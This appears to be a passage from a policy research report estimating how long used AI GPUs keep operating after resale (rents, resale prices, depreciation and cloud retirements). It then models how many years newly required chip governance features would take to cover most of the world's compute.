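Actual rents are far higher. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) lists an A100 at $1.59 an hour from the rental company RunPod in early September 2026. That rent would have to fall by 86% before an owner would save money by switching off a fully rented A100, or by 71% if customers used it half the time. Even with electricity at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a fully rented A100 would cost only about 39 cents an hour.

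The comparison is different at a site that can't get more power, because an old GPU uses power that a newer one could turn into more income. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a critique from the university's technology policy centre, makes this argument, and recent prices show how strong it can be. A B300 rented for $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* prices a new eight-GPU B300 server at about $500,000, or $1.43 per GPU-hour over five years. The server draws about 1.75 kilowatts per GPU, so a B300 earns roughly $5.40 per kilowatt-hour after subtracting the server's cost. The A100 earns $1.96, and would have to rent for about $4.40 an hour to match the B300.

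An owner with no spare power who could buy B300s would therefore already gain by replacing A100s. Many owners can't, because new chips are scarce and older buildings don't suit them. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), a market report from a firm that values loan collateral, reports that GPU clusters need 50 to 120 kilowatts per rack, more than conventional datacenters can supply. An A100 replaced to free up power can still cover its costs wherever power is available, so its owner has a good reason to sell it instead of scrapping it.

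### What companies assume in their accounts

Most large owners now depreciate their servers over five or six years, up from three or four in 2020. The figures below come from company filings and Laurent's and Philpot's summaries of them.

| Company | Assumed life | Change since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers, 6 for others | From 3 to 4 years in January 2020 and later to 6; back to 5 for some servers in January 2025 |
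| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 4 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Current figure dates from early 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Increased in January 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | No change reported |
| Lambda | 5 years | No change reported |
| Nebius | 4 years | No change reported |

The last three are "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. They buy similar Nvidia chips but assume useful lives ranging from four to six years. Amazon shortened its assumed life at the same time as Meta lengthened its own. Amazon attributed its change to the faster pace of AI development, and the change reduced its net income by $677 million over nine months. Meta's change cut its depreciation by $2.9 billion.

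One reason to be wary of these figures is that companies report higher profits when they assume their servers will last longer. DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes *The Economist* as saying that Nvidia's biggest customers had lengthened their servers' assumed lives, which reduced the cost in their accounts. In Epoch AI's model, a datacenter with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years, but $7 billion if it lasts seven. The investor Michael Burry argues that AI chips stay useful for only two or three years and that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

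Depreciation periods, even when set honestly, are poor evidence of how long GPUs last. The hyperscalers' periods cover servers and network equipment in general, and they are forecasts made before most of the AI chips had reached that age. *On GPU Depreciation*, an article from Ornn, a company that trades computing power, says that faster depreciation can bring forward tax savings, so owners have financial reasons to prefer a shorter period as well as a longer one. Owners can also keep running a chip after its accounting life ends.

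### Retirements on record

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, provides the clearest retirement dates. It stopped renting out machines with Nvidia's K80 GPUs on 6 September 2023, according to Microsoft's *Migrate your NC and NC_Promo series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*. Ornn reports that Azure retired machines with P100 and P40 GPUs at about the same time. Nvidia had launched all three GPUs between 2014 and 2016, so Azure retired them seven to nine years after launch.

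Microsoft then retired the V100 on 30 September 2025, about eight years after the chip's launch, though it extended the date to February or March 2026 in four regions and to June 2026 in four others, including one in China. Microsoft's page for Chinese customers lists June 2027 for that region. If the later date is right, some V100s will still be in commercial service ten years after the chip went on sale.

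These periods start at a chip's launch rather than when Azure bought each unit, so a V100 that joined the fleet in 2020 would have served only five or six years by the end of 2025. The records also show only when customers lost access. Microsoft says it removes the virtual machines from their hosts, but it doesn't say what it does with the GPUs.

No large cloud company is known to have begun retiring its A100s. Shekhar (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, confirmed in September 2025 that Microsoft had announced no retirement for Azure's A100 machines. In a February 2026 interview, Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), said that AWS had never retired an A100 server except when one failed. According to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), a machine-written report of the interview, he explained that some scientific customers need more precise arithmetic than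 newer chips offer.

Google claims to run eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization, which fits this pattern, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, made the same claim about the oldest A100s, as Blockworks' *Friday charts* reported. Nvidia, Google and AWS benefit when investors believe that chips last, and "full utilization" can mean that a chip is fully booked rather than always calculating. But several clouds still rent out A100s, which supports the claim that old chips stay in use.

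Large clouds seem to give up few working GPUs in the first six years and then retire a whole generation over a year or two. If they treat later generations as Azure treated its older ones, they will retire the A100 between 2027 and 2029, the H100 between 2029 and 2031, and Blackwell from about 2032. They could retire these chips sooner if power stays scarce and newer chips become easier to buy.

### Rents fell by three quarters, then recovered

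No single series covers rents for the whole period, so the next table combines several. Barkr gives the peak, Princeton CITP cites an index for December 2025, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks one-year contracts. The autumn 2026 figures come from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, and from EconoTimes, including *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

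| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About $8.00 | Peak hourly rate |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Rental index |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Cloud rental |
| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied rental price |

Small movements in the table mean little because advertised prices and completed rental prices differ so much. In mid-October, the median advertised rate was $3.53, while completed rentals averaged $2.74. The broad pattern is clear enough, with the latest figure 63% below the peak and about 70% above the 2025 low.

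A100 rents moved less. Princeton CITP gives $1.35 for December 2025, and RunPod's price in September 2026 was $1.59. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October 2026 that A100 rents had risen since January, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Every GPU the firm tracked was renting for 9% to 143% more than it would have if its rent had fallen in a straight line to zero over six years.

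SemiAnalysis attributes the recovery in early 2026 to demand for AI agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models. Supply also tightened, because memory prices made new servers more expensive and some operators delayed or dropped their plans. By March, customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed contracts through 2028.

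Rents for gaming cards are harder to compare. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* quoted an RTX 4090 at 1.92 yuan (about 27 cents) an hour in China in September. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed one at 6 cents and an RTX 3090 at under 4 cents, but it also listed an H100 at 16 cents, so its lowest offers probably don't reflect what most customers pay. An RTX 3090 draws about 350 watts, which costs around 6 cents an hour at a household electricity price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, so renting it out at the lowest listed price would lose money. Low rents won't make owners give up cards they use for games or private language models, because they have no rental income to compare with the electricity bill.

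### What used GPUs cost

Used GPU prices are less reliable than rental prices, because sellers often accept a different price from the one they advertise. Laurent collected the used prices in 2025 and 2026, mostly from forum posts, dealers and a marketplace that publishes its own estimates.

| GPU | Private sellers | Dealers and marketplaces |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 32 GB | $530 to $1,200 | No figure |
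| A100, 40 GB | $2,000 to $4,500 | About $7,800 refurbished |
| A100, 80 GB | No figure | $7,000 to $9,500 |
| H100, standard card | No figure | $16,000 to $20,000 |
| H100, server module | $18,000, unused | $22,000 to $27,000 |

Barkr's estimates are higher, at $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100 and $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100. Its index of resale prices, which adjusts for the mix of GPUs on sale, rose 18% between July 2024 and March 2026. But Barkr also reports that GPUs lose 30% to 40% of their list price in the first year. Both can be true if GPUs lose most of that value when they go from new to used. Barkr sells valuations to lenders who accept GPUs as security, so it benefits if the market looks predictable.

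Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* claims that the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its original value and the A100 most of its value. If an A100 cost about $12,500 new, dealer prices of $7,000 to $9,500 for the 80 GB version support the A100 claim, since they are 56% to 76% of the original price. Private sales of the 40 GB version at $2,000 to $4,500 don't support it, since those prices are only 16% to 36% of the original.

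Useful price records are even scarcer for gaming cards. Individuals sell most of these cards one at a time, and asking prices vary with condition, warranty and whether the card has mined cryptocurrency. Rental rates give a rough idea of what a card is worth to a business. At 27 cents an hour, an RTX 4090 rented half the time would bring in about $1,200 a year before electricity costs, about three-quarters of its original list price of $1,599.

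### Will there be enough buyers?

Whether this market can absorb the millions of GPUs bought since 2023 is disputed. Princeton CITP's December 2025 critique responds to Nvidia's claim that old training chips move on to less demanding work. The market for older chips was far smaller than Nvidia's datacenter market and hadn't grown as fast. Most businesses rent computing power from hyperscalers and don't need to own GPUs. A buyer of used H100s also needs power, cooling and skilled staff, so the likely buyers are often the companies that have GPUs to sell.

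According to the critique, new generations make this worse because each one lowers what buyers will pay for the previous one, and a new one arrives every 12 to 18 months. Used Tesla cars lost 25% to 30% of their value a year after the company cut prices on new ones, and better GPUs could lower the value of older ones in the same way without any price cut.

Princeton CITP argued that H100 and A100 rents had fallen to running costs plus a small margin, but the $1.35 rent was almost six times the running cost of 23 cents estimated above for an A100. Rents then rose in 2026 while Nvidia was shipping large numbers of Blackwell GPUs, whereas CITP's critique would predict that they would fall.

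In a related argument, Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates calculated that an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year but a loss of more than $4,400 in its fourth (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*). His costs include depreciation and the cost of capital, so his figures measure whether buying the chip was a good investment. An owner can make such a loss on paper and still be better off running the chip. At November's rent, an H100 rented out all year would bring in almost $26,000, and its electricity would cost about $1,100.

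People who expect old chips to keep earning money rely mainly on demand for inference. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, summarises an argument from the research firm Alpine Macro that a larger number of older chips can often replace newer ones for this work, and that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. a16z's *Charts of the Week* noted in November 2025 that CoreWeave's customers were renewing H100 contracts for only 5% less. Blockworks reports an estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing earned $25 billion outside China in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $21 billion in depreciation, a thin margin that excludes the cost of borrowing.

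The evidence from 2026 favours this side, but it comes from a period of shortage, and the largest generations haven't yet reached the used market. Philpot estimates that hyperscalers buy over 8 million GPUs a year, dividing their annual GPU spending of more than $300 billion by an average price of $35,000. He expects today's purchases to reach the used market between 2028 and 2030. Azure's record suggests a later date, but in either case Princeton CITP's argument about oversupply has yet to be tested.

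The dispute matters less for the size of the ungoverned stock than it does for investors. Old GPUs keep running if demand stays high, and if prices collapse, buyers who couldn't afford them before can take them over. Rents would have to fall to a small fraction of their present level before no one could profit from running an A100.

### Where retired servers go

Much of the trade in used GPUs goes through IT asset disposition firms, which buy old equipment, test it, erase its data and resell it. Philpot names Procurri and Bitpro among them, along with resellers such as Alta Technologies. Buyers include neoclouds, smaller businesses, research institutions and companies in places where new GPUs are hard to get. A used eight-GPU H100 server sold for $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026, about a third of the price of a new B300 server.

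Philpot describes hyperscalers as the main suppliers, but Garman has said that AWS has retired no working A100s, and Azure has announced no retirements. The A100s now on sale more likely come from smaller clouds, companies that have ended AI projects, and former cryptocurrency miners. If so, the hyperscalers' stock has hardly begun to reach the used market.

No large cloud company appears to publish what share of its retired GPU servers it destroys, resells whole or breaks up for parts. Current prices suggest that these companies would rarely destroy A100s or H100s. Eight 80 GB A100s are worth at least $56,000 at dealer prices, and a GPU's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so companies don't need to destroy the chip to protect customers' data. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, by the disposal firm HOBI, recommends quick resale. For GPUs as old as the K80, testing and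 shipping may cost more than the GPU would sell for, which makes recycling more likely.

Whole servers are also easier to sell than parts. Barkr found that eight-GPU servers sold about four times as fast as single cards. Many datacenter GPUs are modules that fit only a special circuit board, and Laurent quotes a forum user who had seen A100 modules priced at $2,500 because few people could use them. Philpot found a board with eight A100s on eBay for about $14,500, or $1,800 per GPU. Somebody with the right server could reuse such a board cheaply.

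The size of the used market is just as poorly documented, but a rough estimate is possible. The five hyperscalers accounted for about 60% of Nvidia's datacenter revenue in 2025. If they own the same share of the 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, others own 1.7 million. If 5% to 10% of those are resold each year at $20,000 each, the used market would be 86,000 to 172,000 Hopper GPUs a year, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion.

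If the hyperscalers lost 3% of their 2.6 million Hopper GPUs to failures each year, about 2 million would remain after eight years. If the hyperscalers sold these over four years, 500,000 would reach the market annually, three to six times the present estimate. That gives some support to Princeton CITP's concern about a glut, even if its timing was wrong.

### From a few known owners to many unknown ones

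As long as a hyperscaler owns a GPU, a government can make the company report where the chip is and limit what customers run on it. Resale ends that arrangement, but the chip can still do everything it could before. Two million Hopper GPUs would fill 250,000 eight-GPU servers. If five hyperscalers sold those servers and the average buyer took ten, the number of owners would rise from five to 25,000.

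Each resale makes a GPU's owner harder to find. Nvidia may know its first customer, and a disposal firm knows the next one, but neither has much reason to track the chip after that. Laurent reports that the warranties of two large resellers, ServerMonkey and Alta Technologies, cover only the original buyer, so later owners can't make a claim and have no need to contact the reseller. Registries and buy-backs are attempts to address this problem.

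Buyers in China may pay more than others. Shanghai Metals Market reported an offer of a complete H100 server for 3.4 million yuan in September 2026. That is about $490,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar, or roughly three times the American price early in the year. However, this was a single offer, which may not reflect the market price, and prices had risen everywhere since early in the year. H100 servers are also openly rented in China. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* described a Beijing customer seeking 16 to 32 servers and bidding 88,000 yuan a month for each. Barkr advises lenders to value GPUs lower because export controls rule out legal sales to China, though smugglers have probably already taken hundreds of thousands of H100e there.

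A price collapse would speed up the movement of GPUs to unrecorded owners, because large clouds would have less reason to keep old GPUs and many more people could afford them. At 90% below its early 2026 price, an H100 server would cost $15,000 to $18,000 and could still hold a trillion-parameter model such as Mistral Large 4. It can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load, more than an ordinary household socket supplies, so most buyers would probably be small companies, laboratories and hobbyists with access to a better electricity supply. Consumer cards have had millions of separate owners from the start, even without a price collapse.

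## Turnover models: how many years new restrictions need

A resold GPU still counts as part of the ungoverned stock. That stock's share of the world's computing power shrinks only as old chips stop working and manufacturers add governed ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that chips without governance features will stay in operation for a "substantial transition period" while governed chips gradually spread. A short formula gives a rough estimate of how long that period will last.

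### The basic formula

Let S be the total compute in use on the start date, the day from which every new chip sold has the governance feature. The total grows by a factor of g each year, and old chips drop out at a steady rate d. After t years:

total stock = S × gᵗ

residual stock = S × e^(−dt)

governed share = 1 − e^(−dt) ÷ gᵗ

S cancels out of the last line, so the governed share doesn't depend on how many chips there were at the start. Solving for time, the years needed to reach a governed share s are:

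t = ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ (ln g + d)

The next table uses d = 0.09, which removes about 8.6% of the remaining old chips each year. This rate is close to the high estimate from the failure records and about three times the central one, so it shortens the modelled transition. The fastest growth rate, 3.3 times a year, comes from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*.

| Yearly growth of total stock | Years to 50% governed | Years to 90% governed | Old chips still working at the 90% point | Old chips still working after ten years |
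|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 0.5 | 1.8 | 85% | 41% |
| 1.3 times | 2.0 | 6.5 | 56% | 41% |
| No growth | 7.7 | 25.6 | 10% | 41% |

In the fast case, the governed share reaches 90% while 85% of the old chips are still running, because manufacturers have added so many new chips that the old ones make up only a tenth of the total. The formula adds ln g (1.19 here) to d (0.09), so growth accounts for 93% of the speed of turnover. Without growth, the governed share can rise only as old chips fail and governed ones replace them.

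The loss rate therefore hardly affects the governed share when growth is fast. At Epoch AI's newer growth rate of 2.5 times a year and the central loss rate of about 3%, the share would reach 50% in 0.7 years and 90% in 2.4 years. At the high loss rate, it would reach 90% in 2.3 years. But at the central loss rate, 74% of the old chips would still work after ten years, compared with 41% at the high rate.

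Growth in computing power makes old chips less important mainly for training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for monitoring large training runs. Shavit notes that chips outside the system limit how small a run it can reliably detect, and suggests that older chips may gradually matter less as new ones improve. That is reasonable for frontier training, which needs more compute each year, but the hardware needed to run a finished model does not increase over time.

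### A check against Nvidia's past generations

New generations of Nvidia chips displace old ones much as governed chips would displace ungoverned ones. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by about 2.3 times a year since 2019. Older generations tended to fall below half of that total around four years after their introduction. If a successor arrives about two years after the chip it replaces, the older generation falls below half about two years after the successor's launch.

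With g = 2.3 and d = 0.09, the formula gives only nine months. It assumes that manufacturers switch all their production on one day, but Nvidia sells both the old and new generations for a while. If governance features arrive only with a new generation, turnover could therefore take about a year longer than the formula suggests. A firm cut-off date for sales of the old design would avoid most of that delay.

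### Lead time

The transition can't begin until governed chips are on sale, and estimates of how long that would take vary widely. CNAS's 2024 report, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years of technical work to protect the security hardware adequately against tampering. According to Ansari, the same report adds four years for sufficiently wide deployment, which would bring the total to 5.5 to 8 years.

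It is unclear where those extra four years come from. CNAS's own summary gives a development time but no deployment time. The Forecasting AI Futures blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* interprets the CNAS timetable as 4 to 8 years for development alone if the chips must be fully tamper-proof. It subtracts about a year for progress since 2024 and adds 3 to 5 years to replace the chips in major datacenters, for a total of 6 to 12 years from early 2026. Ansari's eight years include four for deployment, while the blog post's upper estimate of eight years covers only development.

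Ansari's four years would be plausible as a deployment time if growth slowed. With 3% of GPUs lost each year and the total stock growing about 1.7 times a year, the governed share would reach 90% in four years. At the present growth rate of 2.5 times a year, it would reach 98% in that time.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that changing all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS report, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

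Petrie and Aarne take their displacement time from Epoch AI and count it from the launch of a new generation. Epoch AI found that the median time between a chip's release and its last use in frontier training was 2.7 years for all designs and 3.9 years for the V100 and later designs. These medians match the two ends of Petrie and Aarne's range. If these are the figures they used, the count should start when the last ungoverned generation goes on sale, perhaps two years before its governed successor. Displacement would then take only about one to two years after the successor's launch. Either way, the estimate applies only to frontier training.

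*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects that new chips with better security will take at least two years to develop, then more than a year to replace existing chips and make up a large fraction of the stock. Its security standard is demanding because it assumes that the most capable states will have physical access to the chips and try to break their protection.

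Firmware could be ready much sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) roughly estimates that a firmware-only licensing system would take three months for a proof of concept and six months for a more robust version. It describes this system as probably simpler than Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter, because a general licence doesn't need to distinguish between types of work. A restriction on particular language models would probably take longer than six months.

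Policy and production schedules may also delay engineering. Forecasting AI Futures adds about a year for governments to draft rules before chip companies make a full effort. It also notes that a feature built into the chip must fit Nvidia's design cycle, which produces a new architecture every one to two years. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that major changes take three years from design to rollout. Three years is therefore a reasonable central estimate of the lead time for a hardware feature, and six months is the low end for firmware.

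Manufacturers keep selling ungoverned chips throughout the lead time. The next table shows how many times larger the ungoverned stock would be by the end.

| Lead time | Growth of 3.3 times a year | Growth of 2.5 times a year | Growth of 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 18 months | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 years | 119 | 39 | 2.9 |

Even with CNAS's shortest development time, the amount of ungoverned compute would grow about sixfold during development if growth returned to 3.3 times a year, or fourfold at the present rate. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the longer development takes, the more chips there will be without governance mechanisms, so they consider proposals that need large changes to chip designs less promising. In 2023, Shavit wrote that hundreds of thousands of specialised chips had already been sold. By the end of 2025, the five largest designers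 had sold about 20 million.

If growth stays the same, delaying the restrictions by a year postpones 90% coverage by a year. It also multiplies the remaining stock of chips without governance features by g, the annual growth factor, and that increase lasts until the extra chips fail.

### Whether the growth can last

Growth of 2.5 times a year can't continue for long. The estimated 42 million H100e sold by September 2026 would rise to roughly 50 million by the end of the year and, at that growth rate, to almost 2 billion by the end of 2030. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that each H100e needs 700 watts of datacenter power in 2026. Even if the power needed per H100e fell by 20% a year, 2 billion H100e would need about 560 gigawatts, more than 40% of the 1,350 gigawatts of US generating capacity that Dean projects for 2027.

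Dean expected the world's stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. A factor of 1.65 comes from making more chips and 1.35 from making them more efficient. The main limits are advanced packaging, which connects a processor to its memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e by the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. The forecast of 40 million by the end of 2026 now looks somewhat low.

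Dean expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25 times. If chips kept improving by 1.35 times a year, the computing power sold each year would be about 1.7 times the previous year's. CNAS (2026) reports that company leaders already consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck.

Money is another limit. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected global computing capacity to grow by a factor of 2 to 3 that year, because hyperscalers planned to spend about 70% more and chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and Epoch AI saw no guarantee that investment would keep growing rapidly after 2026.

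The stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising. Suppose buyers acquired 30 million H100e in 2026 and kept spending the same amount each year, while chips became 30% more cost-effective annually. The total would grow from 50 million to 89 million H100e in 2027, a factor of 1.8, and by a factor of 1.4 in 2030. If every chip sold from the start of 2027 were governed, the governed share would reach 90% in just over five years.

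The table's no-growth case would require a much sharper fall. With 9% of the stock failing each year, buyers would need only about 4.5 million H100e a year to replace the losses, 85% less than they bought in 2026. A financial crash or a war that stopped chip production in Taiwan could cause such a drop, but no growth is a poor central forecast. Growth of about 1.7 times a year is more reasonable for the period after a requirement takes effect around 2030.

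### Wear-out instead of constant loss

The formula assumes that a ten-year-old GPU is no more likely to fail than a new one, which the failure records can't confirm. Suppose instead that GPUs fail at 3% a year until age six and at 20% a year after that. The 20% is invented to show the effect of wear-out.

The wear-out row below assumes that the ungoverned GPUs are one year old on average when the requirement begins, because recent sales make up most of the stock.

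| Loss pattern | Still working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, d = 0.09 | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| Constant, d = 0.03 | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 3% a year, then 20% from age six | 86% | 28% | 3% |

Wear-out makes little difference to the governed share while the total is growing quickly, because the share passes 90% before many old chips are six years old. It matters far more for the residual stock, which would fall by 90% in about 15 years with wear-out, compared with 26 years at a constant annual loss rate of 9% and 77 years at 3%. Nobody has shown that GPUs can last 77 years, so the constant-loss results become less believable after the first decade.

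### What to count

Governed chips would probably be faster than the chips they replace, so their share of the total depends on the unit of measurement. The next table illustrates this using Blackwell GPUs as a stand-in for governed chips and Hopper GPUs for ungoverned ones. It gives Blackwell's share of the two generations combined at the end of 2025, after about a year of large-scale sales.

| Unit | Hopper | Blackwell | Blackwell's share |
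|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 4.3 million | 3.4 million | 44% |
| Copies of Mistral Large 4 they can hold | 540,000 | 850,000 | 61% |
| Memory | 430 million GB | 800 million GB | 65% |
| Arithmetic speed | 4.3 million H100e | 8.5 million H100e | 66% |
| AI agents they can serve | 6 million | 86 million, B300s only | 93% |

Turnover is nearly the same whether measured by memory or arithmetic speed, so counting in H100e doesn't badly misstate turnover by memory. Turnover by number of GPUs is slower, because each new chip has more computing power. If the number of datacenter GPUs grew 1.65-fold a year, the rate Dean gives for chip production, new restrictions would take 4.3 years to cover 90% of GPUs at a 3% annual loss rate. At the same loss rate, they would take 2.4 years to cover 90% of computing power if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

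Counting GPUs is more appropriate when one machine is enough to cause harm. The number of agents served better measures who can do AI work on a large scale. A government could truthfully announce that governed chips provide 93% of the capacity for agents while most GPUs remain ungoverned.

If the standard is a fixed capability level, the count also has to include old GPUs that become capable later. Suppose 40% of the old GPUs can run a model of that level on the start date, and better small models let all that still work do so five years later. At a 3% annual loss rate, 86% of the original GPUs would still work by then, so the number of old GPUs that can run such a model would have more than doubled.

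### Consumer cards turn over more slowly

Consumer cards need a separate calculation because gamers' spending hasn't grown like datacenter spending. The earlier estimate was that 15 million cards with at least 16 GB of memory had been sold by the end of 2025. If that stock grew by about a third in 2026, it would reach about 20 million by the end of the year, with the same twofold uncertainty.

If the number of such cards grew 20% a year and 4% of the old ones failed annually, a requirement would cover half of all cards after 3.1 years and 90% after 10.4. If sales were instead constant at 5 million cards a year, all governed from the start, and there were 20 million old cards, coverage would reach 50% in 3.7 years but 90% only after 22. Wear-out matters more here than for datacenter GPUs because the old cards remain a large share of the total for longer.

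Some proposals would never cover consumer GPUs. Shavit excludes consumer devices, arguing that using hardware to enforce rules on them would mean policing how individuals use their own computers, which would be ethically unacceptable. Yet Shavit acknowledges that people could run copied models on consumer GPUs. If a requirement applied only to datacenter chips, no consumer cards would be governed, and their number could keep rising.

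### Partial compliance

If only a fraction c of new compute is governed, the formula becomes:

governed share = c × (1 − e^(−dt) ÷ gᵗ)

The share can never exceed c. Nvidia supplied about 66% of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, so a rule that applied only to Nvidia could cover at most about two-thirds of the total unless Nvidia's share of sales rose.

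If total compute multiplies by 2.5 each year and 10% of new compute escapes the rule, the governed share still reaches 85% after three years, but the amount of ungoverned compute rises to 2.4 times its starting level. This happens because one-tenth of rapidly growing sales is far more than the 3% of old chips that fail each year.

Ungoverned compute starts to increase immediately if the fraction escaping the rule is greater than:

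d ÷ (ln g + d)

At a 3% loss rate, this threshold is 3.2% of new compute with growth of 2.5 times a year, and about 10% with growth of 1.3 times a year. A leak below the threshold only postpones the increase, because a fixed fraction of growing sales eventually exceeds the losses.

Huawei alone provided about 3% of the computing power that the five designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. If it kept that share and the United States and its allies couldn't impose the rule on its chips, the world's ungoverned stock would hardly shrink at first and would then grow. Most of that growth would be in China, so the ungoverned stock within reach of other governments could still fall. Smuggled chips wouldn't add to the ungoverned stock if they had a governance feature that kept working after export.

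### Buying ahead of the deadline

A long lead time also lets customers buy chips before the rule applies. If the total stock is growing by a factor of 1.7 a year at the start date, first-year sales would equal about 73% of the existing stock. If customers bought a fifth of those chips early, without governance features, the ungoverned stock would be about 15% larger and the governed share would reach each later level about three months late. For a stock of 400 million H100e, these early purchases would total 58 million H100e, more than all the AI computing power in use at the end of 2026.

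There may not be enough spare production for datacenter customers to buy so far ahead. If factories are already making as many chips as they can, early orders mostly change who receives them. Manufacturers could still add to the stock of ungoverned chips by making the old design until the last permitted day, even if the governed version were ready months earlier. Early purchases of consumer cards would be harder to predict, but gaming cards are easy to store, and dealers could expect higher prices for them after the deadline.

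The wording of the rule would affect how much buying ahead is possible. A rule that covers only chips made after a certain date would let manufacturers build up stock beforehand and sell it later. If the rule instead covered all chips sold after that date, they could sell leftover stock only in countries without the rule.

### Scenarios for both classes of GPU

The scenarios below are original calculations, not published forecasts. They assume a decision at the start of 2027, when 50 million H100e of datacenter chips and 20 million large consumer cards are in use. The years to 50% and 90% coverage are counted from the decision, so they include the lead time. The growth column gives the yearly growth factor before and after the start date. The scenarios also assume that loss rates are constant, all new chips comply, and nobody buys chips early to avoid the restrictions.

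| Scenario | Lead time | Growth before, after | Yearly loss | Ungoverned at start date | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Ungoverned ten years after start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datacenter, central | 3 years | 2.0, 1.7 | 3% | 400 million H100e | 4.2 | 7.1 | 300 million H100e |
| Datacenter, firmware only | 6 months | 2.5, 2.5 | 3% | 79 million H100e | 1.2 | 2.9 | 59 million H100e |
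| Datacenter, boom then slowdown | 3 years | 2.5, 1.3 | 3% | 780 million H100e | 5.4 | 10.9 | 580 million H100e |
| Datacenter, early slowdown | 3 years | 1.3, 1.3 | 3% | 110 million H100e | 5.4 | 10.9 | 81 million H100e |
| Datacenter, high losses | 3 years | 2.0, 1.7 | 9% | 400 million H100e | 4.1 | 6.7 | 160 million H100e |
| Consumer, central | 3 years | 1.2, 1.2 | 4% | 35 million cards | 6.1 | 13.4 | 23 million cards |
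| Consumer, quick start | 18 months | 1.3, 1.3 | 4% | 30 million cards | 3.8 | 9.1 | 20 million cards |
| Consumer, constant sales | 3 years | 5 million cards a year | 4% | 32 million cards | 8.7 | 33 | 21 million cards |
| Consumer, high losses | 3 years | 1.2, 1.2 | 10% | 35 million cards | 5.5 | 11.2 | 13 million cards |

In the central scenarios, governed chips provide 90% of datacenter computing power by early 2034 but don't make up 90% of large consumer cards until 2040. In 2040, 300 million H100e of ungoverned datacenter chips would remain, six times the whole stock at the end of 2026. If GPUs wore out after six years, as in the earlier example, about 110 million H100e would remain, twice the 2026 stock.

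The 33-year figure in the constant-sales scenario depends heavily on the assumption that old cards never wear out. If their yearly loss rate rose from 4% to 20% at age six, coverage would reach 90% about 11 years after the start date instead of 30.

The two slowdown scenarios reach 50% and 90% coverage on the same dates, but the boom leaves seven times as much ungoverned compute. The whole difference arises during the three-year lead time, before any governed chip goes on sale.

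## Precedents: rules that applied only to new products

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Gomes argues that governance can work without covering every chip, as long as it covers the new compute entering the ecosystem. Gomes calls the old chips "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one". Governments phased out ozone-destroying gases (under the Montreal Protocol) and leaded petrol by setting stricter standards for new production and tolerating a transition of several years. If every new AI chip has a governance feature, the ungoverned fraction will shrink as the new chips spread.

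This argument depends on new chips displacing old ones quickly, the feature continuing to work, and few new chips escaping the rule. Gomes accepts that smugglers would get some chips past the rule and suggests export enforcement, ownership tracking and inspections in response. The argument also depends on the old chips being unable to do unacceptable harm while they last, which Gomes discusses much less.

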